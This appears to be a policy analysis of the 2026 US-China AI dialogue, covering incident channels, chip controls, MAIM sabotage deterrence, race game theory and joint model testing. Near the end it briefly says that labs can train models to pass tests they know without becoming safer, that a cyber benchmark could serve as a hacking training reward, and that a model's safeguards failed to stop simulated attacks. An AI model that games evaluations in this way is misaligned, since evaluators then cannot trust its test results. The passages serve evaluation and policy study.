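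The difference between "by" and "in" is slightly larger, since the American "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese "in November" fixed the month. Xinhua also reported that the next round would take place in November. A November meeting would have satisfied both texts, so the difference probably reflects ordinary caution about dates.

Neither government named anyone to lead the dialogue or run the channel, set a schedule beyond the next exchange, or defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz also points out that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. The word "established" in the American text makes the dialogue sound more complete than the Chinese text does, but both governments had only agreed to create the channel.

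According to ABC News, China's Foreign Ministry said the summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between the two countries' militaries. This could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI system caused an accident at sea or in the air, because the commanders involved would need to reach each other directly.

Within days, officials on both sides were describing the dialogue's limits. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. When a journalist asked Guo whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, he said the UN should remain the main channel. The two governments can hold these positions and still meet, as long as they discuss only their own countries' systems.

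### Bessent's agenda

The most detailed public description of what the dialogue is for came from Bessent. He spoke on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, a week before leaving for China. As *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, he gave three practical aims:

- to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before their release;
- to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology;
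- to set up a direct channel through which either government could alert the other to a serious incident.

He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned his listeners not to underestimate how much the two countries' interests differed.

The first aim, which concerns testing before release, is new. In September the governments had agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, a vague commitment. Testing is a more specific subject, and both countries have specialists in it, at CAISI in the United States and at bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory in China. In 2023 Matt Sheehan advised the two governments to start with subjects like this.

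But Bessent was describing what the Americans expected. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list these areas of work. Exchanging methods is much less intrusive than the joint testing that worried Chinese experts, so China might accept it, but its government has not publicly said that it will.

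### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the leaders' summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The White House appears not to have released a readout. The available information comes from the Chinese account and from interviews Trump and Bessent gave to American television.

The Chinese account comes from Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a Xinhua report carried by Guangming Online. Xi said that the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but the report does not link this plan to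 AI.

A day later, Bessent made a much more specific claim, telling CNBC that one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement between the presidents on military AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua does not mention this agreement or any military use of AI.

Bessent's wording also varied within the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These would be very different promises. Under the first, an air-defence system could not fire at an incoming missile on its own. Under the last, a commander could launch an operation and then let armed drones choose their targets, because a human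 had been involved at the start. All three also leave unclear what counts as human involvement, which could be anything from making the decision to watching a screen.

Even the narrowest version calls for caution, because it would go well beyond the 2024 Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which took more than a year to negotiate and which both governments published. If Xi had now accepted a human role in every major military operation, that would be a large policy change, and one would expect a text.

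There are two reasonable explanations. Xi may have said in the meeting that AI must remain under human control, as Xinhua reports, and Bessent may have taken this as a promise that covered the armed forces. Or the presidents may have discussed military AI directly, and China may have preferred not to publish the result, perhaps because its military had not approved the wording. The first explanation is simpler because it doesn't assume that anything was kept secret. Either way, the public evidence is one American official's account of a conversation, which neither country's armed forces can use as instructions.

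Trump also told NBC that both leaders had a strong interest in the subject and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement, but in the quoted words Trump was giving an opinion he believed Xi shared. He acknowledged that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails.

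The remark is still of some interest because it differs from what Trump had said before. In September he wanted to leave AI where it was and named the Justice Department as the only guardrail. By November he said that some guardrails were good and that he and Xi agreed about it. He now talks about the subject differently, but so far there is no sign of a change in policy.

### No global rules, and fewer chips

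On the day he praised minimum guardrails, Trump also said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation of "Super Intelligence". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump's administration had asked the G20, the group of large economies that the United States is hosting in December, not to govern AI.

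Trump can support the dialogue that the two governments agreed in September while opposing every rule that other governments propose, because the dialogue consists of an exchange of views and a way to send warnings. Neither requires an American lab to change its models. The two positions would be harder to reconcile if officials tried to make "minimum guardrails" binding on companies.

The new chip restrictions were a more direct challenge to China. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

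Bessent defended the restrictions in the same CNBC interview where he reported the military agreement. He said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He expected the government to ensure that the "proper chip restrictions" were in place. He said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence but had ordered few.

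His argument links the two halves of the administration's policy by treating Chinese AI both as a danger to discuss with Beijing and as a reason to limit China's supply of chips. An official who holds this view sees no contradiction in restricting sales and discussing shared risks in the same week. The combination looks worse from Beijing. Chinese experts already suspected that Americans used safety to slow China down, and now the official in charge of the safety talks was citing the danger of Chinese models to support the chip controls.

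Domestic politics also affected the timing. Nvidia's sales to China had come under scrutiny because of a scandal over its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Chinese woman whom American security services reportedly suspected of spying. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusations groundless. Bessent had voiced disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the chip restrictions, but played this down after the summit. He also said Trump and Xi did not discuss the allegations.

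The restrictions did not stop the presidents from meeting, and Xinhua described the meeting warmly. China had not broken off contact the way it did over Taiwan in 2022. But the presidents had planned the meeting long before, and a host rarely cancels his own summit, while officials can more easily delay a lower-level session without saying why. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as tests of the improved relations.

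### What exists in December 2026

The commitments differ a good deal in how firm they are:

| Commitment | Who has stated it | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments | Agreed, with one known session, in New York on 20 September |
| Next session, in or by November | Both governments | No public report that it took place |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Agreed, with no announcement that it is in operation |
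| Military crisis communications | Both governments, though China gave more detail | Agreed to sign a memorandum |
| Human role in major military decisions | Bessent | No published text and no Chinese confirmation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | Undefined |

On 17 November, with two weeks of the month left, the governments had not announced a separate date for the AI session, according to EconoTimes. They may have met privately, or they may regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) refers to a "new Shenzhen dialogue" in its summary of his speech. But Xinhua did not describe the meeting as a session of the dialogue. Even if the meeting counted, the work Bessent described would still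 be undone, because the presidents also had tariffs, Taiwan and Iran to discuss and could not have compared methods for testing models.

Neither government has publicly named a head of the dialogue. Bessent speaks for it on the American side and led the New York talks with He Lifeng. It is still unclear from the public record who is responsible in China, an uncertainty Sheehan warned of in 2023. The commerce ministry counts the New York session as part of the trade consultations, while the Foreign Ministry refers to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" without mentioning trade.

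On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as work in progress, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, there was no public information about who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert. It may have progressed privately since then. If an AI agent from one country broke into a ministry in the other tomorrow, officials would presumably rely on their existing phone contacts.

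The next chance for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be the presidents' fourth meeting of the year. Trump told Fox News that he expected Xi to attend, as the Russian site Life.ru reported in *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). They will also have urgent trade issues to discuss, since the tariff truce expires in January 2027 and they have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. An AI dialogue that is part of the trade talks could benefit from a deal in Miami or suffer if the truce collapses.

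### Pomp and working groups

Much of the press was unimpressed by the September summit. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* says Xi's visit was marked "more by pomp than substance". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche criticized the channel itself, arguing that the countries still had no shared idea of which incidents deserved a warning or how to respond to one. A technical failure could therefore still look like an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that cooperation might begin with sharing non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could limit even that.

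The summit's defenders accept that it produced no breakthrough. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued it for creating working groups that could keep disputes from growing. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than friendship between two leaders. He has a point about the leaders, since Trump's opinion of AI risk changed several times in 2026 and a channel that depended on it would be of little use.

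Wang's argument depends on the working-level meetings taking place, and few are known to have done so. Biden's dialogue with Xi never got past its first meeting, and Trump's took four months to hold one. Trump and Xi have kept returning to the subject and have agreed on a channel that Biden never obtained, but the two governments have not yet confirmed a second meeting.

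## Should the two countries talk before they escalate?

Sullivan thinks diplomacy on AI is essential precisely because the competition is so intense. Other writers fear that one country might take drastic action against the other's AI, and they want the governments to talk before it comes to that. Their argument has five steps:

1. If one country gets far enough ahead in AI, its rival may see the lead as a threat to its survival.
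2. That fear tempts the rival to escalate, which means harming or threatening the other country in order to stop or outpace its AI work. It might use sabotage, cut off technology or threaten force.
3. These actions are costly and hard to reverse.
4. Talks are cheap, and they reveal what the other side fears.
5. So the two countries should talk before they escalate.

Even a modest chance of success justifies trying talks if they have little downside and escalation would do great harm. This argument is much weaker if governments don't have the fear described in the first step, or if talks have more downside than they seem to.

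### Why a rival's lead could look like a threat

The first step is easier for Americans to judge with the roles reversed, as in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. If Chinese labs had overtaken the American ones and were close to building AI that improves itself, Washington would probably treat this as an emergency, and officials might well propose sabotage.

Nuclear weapons have not usually had this effect, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a simple explanation. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits normally survives, because its ability to strike back deters its rival. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, a country with a one-in-ten chance of destroying the other's arsenal would need a prize worth nine times the damage from retaliation before attacking made sense. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting is dangerous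 whether or not the winner controls its AI. The model assumes that a winner that kept control would dominate the loser completely, leaving it unable to strike back. If the winner lost control, the loser would share in the disaster.

Complete domination is a strong assumption. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. They also doubt that leaders would fight over something they have never seen and may dismiss as science fiction. It is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

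But Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis. The first two steps therefore seem plausible in the future, though they poorly describe how either government behaved in 2025.

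Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that motivate a country to race also make racing dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, each country has a strong reason to stop the other from building it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops this fear into a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They predict that a country making a bid for dominance through AI will provoke its rivals into disabling the project. A country that expects this has less reason to try. They believe the two powers are already close to this situation, whether or not they recognize it.

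Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on a rival's AI developers. The next step is hidden sabotage that makes the rival's models train badly for no obvious reason. Then come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. At the top, a country threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and say they are describing a form of deterrence, not advocating attacks.

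Communication matters in this theory because a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Each government also needs to know what actions the other might take and what would provoke them, or it could mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest an understanding that neither country will fortify its data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections, which would let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from data centres serving ordinary customers.

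*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses little faith in agreements without threats. It argues that a voluntary halt would fail because militaries want the hacking abilities that would trigger it. It suggests that MAIM could begin without long treaty negotiations, as soon as both governments understood their situation. So it favors early communication between governments, but mainly to make the threat of sabotage clear.

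Hendrycks gave diplomatic talks a larger role in a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja write that governments can start with vague limits and use continuing dialogue to explain how they would respond to particular developments. If all other communication fails, they say, early escalation itself signals that a rival has crossed a line.

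This last idea fits badly with the rest of the theory. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends hidden sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, which gives the attacker cover. But a lab that blames its own software for a failure has received no message. If it does suspect sabotage, it may blame the wrong country, as the victims of the Hugging Face break-in did for two days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not depend on knowing who is responsible, since the risk of sabotage alone makes racing less attractive. That may be true, but someone still has to tell the developer which activity to stop, because it cannot learn that from an unexplained failure.

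Other critics doubt that the threats would keep the peace. Robert Wright, who interviewed Hendrycks about the paper, thinks the rules are much fuzzier than those of nuclear deterrence. In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, he argues that MAIM would work only if each government usually understood when the other felt threatened, and he thinks the United States has historically been very bad at this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that labs may become much harder to hack or sabotage. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be far more dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, would rather rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience than on threats of preventive war.

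### Three claims that MAIM depends on

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the theory into three claims that people can judge separately. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China might attack, but the logic would be the same with the roles reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
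|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | About 60% |
| If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

The first claim could be wrong because nuclear weapons would still protect China. Even a clever attack on its arsenal might leave dozens of warheads, enough to make China hard to push aside. Chinese leaders may also fail to see the danger in time. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so American success might surprise them.

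On the second claim, China might be afraid enough to consider an attack but still hold back because it fears American retaliation or hopes to catch up by copying or stealing American models. There may also be no obvious moment to act, since American companies could expand their projects gradually. Delaney answers that uncertainty can itself deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and this probably makes it more careful.

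The third claim depends on American politics. Voters would presumably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. But officials might think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. They might also see backing down as weakness, or move the work to better-protected sites. Delaney also sees room for a bargain, because if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI.

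Multiplying the three estimates gives a probability of about 25% that MAIM slows the race. The estimates are one researcher's judgments. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. The original estimates also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome deterrence is supposed to prevent.

MAIM could fail because one government misjudges the other. An American official might learn in a private meeting that a Chinese warning was serious. Delaney notes that a gradual series of attacks could also show seriousness, perhaps more convincingly than words. But the attacks would do damage even if they were understood as intended, so the risk of misjudgment is a good reason to talk first.

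### When talking could change the choice

A simple game shows what talks could achieve. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show how much one country values each outcome. The other country values its own outcomes in the same way.

| Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 1 |
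| Hold back | 3 | 0 |

Each country scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Talk alone doesn't change the outcome, because a country does better by breaking its promise even if it is certain its rival will keep its own.

Now suppose that a country racing alone may lose control of its AI, and that this risk lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. Let *q* be the probability one government assigns to the other holding back.

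- Racing is worth 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*), which equals 1 + *q*.
- Holding back is worth 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*), which equals 3*q*.

Holding back is better when 3*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, or when *q* is greater than one half, so each country now prefers restraint if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back. This kind of game is called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is one.

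A loss of control would hurt both countries, but accounting for this, rather than reducing only one of the four numbers, barely changes the result. Suppose any race, by one country or both, brings a 10% chance of a disaster worth −16 to each. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16, which is again 2. Racing together falls to −0.7 and holding back alone falls to −1.6. Holding back now becomes the better choice when the chance that the other country also holds back reaches about 47%.

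In the second game, talks could change what each government believes about the other. If they raised *q* from 30% to 60%, both countries would switch from racing to restraint without any change in what they wanted. On 8 September 2026, Bessent gave his belief about China as the reason not to pause, in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right about China, racing is the better choice in both games. The Center still wanted the administration to try a serious dialogue, which would at least test his belief.

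Talks could also turn the first game into the second if they convinced a government that losing control was a real danger. But they could not reduce the rewards of winning. In the first game, a country would keep a promise only if breaking it brought a penalty or keeping it brought an extra reward.

Promises are weak evidence even in the second game. A country that secretly plans to race gets 2 if its rival holds back but only 1 if its rival races too, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. To be convincing, a government would have to do something that a secret racer would avoid, such as letting the other side inspect a project. A rival's progress in AI is hard to observe, which makes such evidence valuable but also difficult to provide.

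### Which game are they in?

Whether the two countries should talk first depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a race in which disaster would destroy both countries becomes a stag hunt once the risk of disaster is high enough. In a stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back if the other does. The risk has to pass 50% if disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The danger of losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, but it does make a government want more assurance that the rival will hold back before it does so itself.

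Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, an estimate based on surveys of experts. Their formulas give clear results for two equally capable countries when the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible:

- If losing control would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both countries race.
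- If it would cost between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, each holds back only if it expects the other to do so.
- If it would cost more than about 8.9 times as much, each holds back whatever the other does.

Trust is decisive only in the middle range. When one country is ahead, another outcome is possible in the model: the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. This makes the trust dilemma harder to apply to the United States and China, because China is some months behind. If that happened, better understanding would not be enough, since the country behind would prefer to race even if it were sure that the leader had stopped.

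The model also assumes that the harm from losing control is known and the same for both players, while real governments act on their own opinions of it. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of superintelligence is rising, but the government actions they cite date mostly from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration turned against AI safety. The alarm over Mythos in 2026 is better evidence of a change in Washington, though officials worried mainly about hacking.

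Two RAND studies support a similar conclusion. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries tend to speed up when they think the benefits of being first exceed the risks. When they think the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that including the risks of misuse and misaligned AI in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. These models can't predict what Trump or Xi will do, but they suggest that talks should start with evidence about the dangers, because promises of restraint mean little until both governments believe the dangers are real.

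### Objections to talking

Talks give the weaker country time to catch up only if the leader stops work or relaxes its restrictions while they last, and the dialogue of 2026 requires neither. Long talks could even help the United States. If China feared a permanent American lead, it would have to act before the lead became permanent, and talks could keep it patient. Some Chinese strategists seem to suspect this. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told one in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to coordinate on nuclear weapons. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the man replied, as Beall recalls in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

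A better reason for doubt is that diplomacy may be too slow if the two governments wait until one sees the other's AI taking off. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between AI taking over its own development and the arrival of superintelligence. The governments needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, so this objection is a reason to start talks early.

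**Promises are easy to break.** The payoff example shows this, and Americans can point to earlier bargains with China that disappointed them. But threats can also be empty, as China's many final warnings show, so a government that dismisses talks because words are unreliable has the same reason to doubt deterrence. Some talks also require no promises. If American officials explain which kind of cyberattack they would treat as an act of war, China benefits from knowing this even if it distrusts everything else they say. Beall similarly thinks a shared danger can support cooperation without trust, because each country would suffer from an accident at the other's companies.

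**Pressure makes a rival more willing to negotiate.** Beall went to China sceptical of broad cooperation and came back convinced that Trump's pressure was working. The Communist Party advisers, lab directors and strategists he met all complained about export controls, limits on renting computing power abroad and lists of restricted companies. Then they asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition. He concludes that the 2024 Geneva talks failed because the United States had no leverage, and that it had gained leverage by May 2026.

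The history does not fit this well. The chip controls were already 19 months old when the delegations met in Geneva, and if they gave the US leverage, it did not produce results. Mythos appeared shortly before the May 2026 summit and may explain the new interest at least as well as the controls do. Beall also wants the controls to tighten whatever China does. A restriction helps in bargaining when the other side can get it lifted, or avoid a worse one, by giving something up. If the controls will tighten anyway, China has no reason to make concessions over them.

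Pressure may still help get Chinese officials' attention, since they might see little need to meet about the rivalry if it isn't hurting them. But Beall's evidence comes from his conversations with people who had a reason to complain to an American visitor, so it can't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of fear about AI.

One objection to talks is that they would lend China legitimacy or reveal secrets. Toner suspects that China wants AI talks mainly for prestige. If so, the US would give up little by agreeing to them, because Trump had already given Xi far more prestige with a state visit than a meeting of AI specialists could.

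Revealing secrets is a more serious concern. An official who explains what the government fears also reveals where it feels weak. If a government names the exact point at which it would act, its rival can go right up to that point. Hendrycks and Khoja would leave some ambiguity for this reason. The Carnegie Endowment recommends a conversation limited to extreme risks, which would also reduce what each side has to disclose. Officials could compare their fears about AI-designed weapons, for example, without describing how their best models work.

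Labs may also have fewer technical secrets than they think. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that a single unknown flaw in a phone or in workplace messaging software would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Diplomats who keep to an agreed agenda would probably reveal little by comparison. But talks would unavoidably reveal some intentions, which are harder to steal than documents, because a government that tells the other nothing about its fears gives up the main benefit that talks are supposed to bring.

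### Are chip controls already escalation?

The controls count as escalation under the definition in the argument's second step because, as the Cairo Review essay says, they aim to slow Chinese AI companies. This is true even if they also protect national security. The controls began more than a year before Woodside, so in this sense the two countries had escalated before they talked.

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with spying and does not include the controls. Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss them separately, mostly as a way to keep chips from terrorists and hostile small states. Wright suspects that China finds the controls far more threatening than American policymakers realise. If he is right, Washington may believe it is still competing normally while Beijing believes the attack has begun. MAIM depends on both governments agreeing on the steps of escalation,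 so a disagreement about the first step is a serious problem.

Wright also connects the controls to Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. A war would probably disable TSMC's factories, which gave China a reason not to invade when it could buy the chips freely. The controls have weakened that reason, even if nobody in Washington intended this. If the United States seemed about to reach AGI first, China might even want to destroy the factories. Nobody knows how much chips affect Chinese leaders' thinking about Taiwan.

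Chip controls fit the third step of the argument less well. They are costly, but Washington can reverse them quickly, as it did with the H20 chip in 2025. Their effects last longer, because China has turned more to its own chipmakers. In autumn 2025, China announced its own controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. Sullivan describes those controls as extreme. Both governments now have restrictions they can trade away, but these restrictions have also given each country a reason to become self-sufficient.

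In November 2026, Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, which shows that governments can talk without first easing the pressure on each other. Beall had recommended a similar mix of pressure and talks in May. He proposed a "competition floor", above which the United States would compete as hard as it could and below which the two countries would cooperate on a few shared dangers.

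It is too early to say that applying pressure did no harm. If the AI session promised for November did not take place, the chip restrictions might be the reason, or there might be a different one.

The November case doesn't refute the claim that talks should come before sabotage or force, because neither government is known to have attacked the other's AI projects. Washington can still lift a chip restriction, and Chinese companies can adapt to one. After an attack on a data centre, officials would have to decide within days whether to retaliate, while dealing with counterparts they had barely spoken to about AI.

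## What could the talks cover without limiting AI development?

Officials from each country could learn what the other fears without slowing anyone's AI development. Four subjects recur in the proposals: testing models for extreme risks, keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists, research on controlling AI, and military uses. Each would require the two countries to share information they might rather keep secret.

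### The agendas on offer in autumn 2026

On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster China Central Television, posted two principles for talks. The first was that participants should jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition". The second was that the United States should prove its rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Much of the post attacked Anthropic, accusing it of covertly monitoring users.

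*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the United States already meets most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of advanced models from January 2028. This reading is generous, because Illinois is only one state and the Trump administration was still keeping its own framework for reviewing new models secret in September.

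American officials had a narrower agenda. According to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress, they wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and suggested that labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. This would suit an administration that dislikes regulation, and labs know their own models best. But the labs would have to trust competitors with sensitive information, and Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access its Claude models. The Center for American Progress also considers self-policing inadequate after the summer's escapes.

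It proposed five deliverables of its own for September. The governments have achieved one of them, at least on paper, and part of another:

| Proposed deliverable | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Incident channel agreed, not known to be working |
| A definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing, meaning deliberately slowing or staging AI development | None published |
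| A working group on testing and restrictions, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue with an exchange due in November, but no announced working group on this |
| A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | None |
| A statement by both presidents on loss of control and pacing | None |

By October the discussion had become more modest. At a Brookings event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which officials would first share limited or already public information about worrying incidents, then share more over time. Matt Sheehan favoured technical exchanges that require no promise of restraint. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong model for now because the two countries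 see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

### What the two countries already agree on

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in what each country writes for its own public. In April 2024 they collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and compared them in the original languages. Their main results were:

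| Overlap | Risks | Ways of managing them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, and users who lack information about the system they are using | Using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, and systems that are fragile or hard to explain | Testing, outside audits, registering models, and labelling AI-made content |
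| Weak | Privacy | Legal liability, disclosure, and limits on data or computing power |

The US and China agree most on ordinary product quality and only partly on weapons and hacking. One Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The Biden administration wanted to know how much AI would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find online. So two evaluators could both report that a model is safe on chemistry, even though one tested whether it refuses to discuss a forbidden topic and the other tested whether its answers would help someone poison people.

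The comparison is old and relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that the subjects countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing. They recommend that governments talk about national security, including which abilities to test for and what results should cause alarm, and leave commercial product safety to standards bodies. That division seems sensible because officials have little time together and companies already have commercial reasons to make their products reliable.

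### Testing models for extreme risks

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes starting with testing methods. Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative and convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, compares testing a model before release to crash-testing a car. But a model can change after release, because developers update it and users discover new abilities. He suggests that the two countries compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release.

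The United States would gain if Chinese labs, which test less for severe risks, caught a dangerous ability before putting a model's weights online. China would learn from people who have tested stronger models than its own. Singer thinks the conversation has become possible since the Geneva meeting, partly because the Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's.

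Singer thinks neither side should use the talks to explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or to share the specialist knowledge that goes into models in fields such as biology, where it could help people make weapons as well as medicines. He wants American officials to ask the labs what might reveal trade secrets or security information, while remembering that the labs have their own interests.

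These limits matter because a good test of an ability can also help someone build it. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets with each, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. An evaluator uses the score to judge how dangerous the model is, but a lab could also use it as a training reward to make the model better at hacking, since the model would learn to repeat whatever earned more points. Partial credit makes this easier because the model can learn from attacks it didn't finish.

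Evaluators also try to find out the most a model can do, which may mean getting past its safeguards. Attackers could use the same techniques. A lab that knows exactly what is in a test can train its model to pass without making it any safer.

Governments can still publish a lot safely. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its choice, which the best models did on about 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot and the Chinese government can learn from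 these results what worries the Americans, while criminals learn little about how to carry out an attack.

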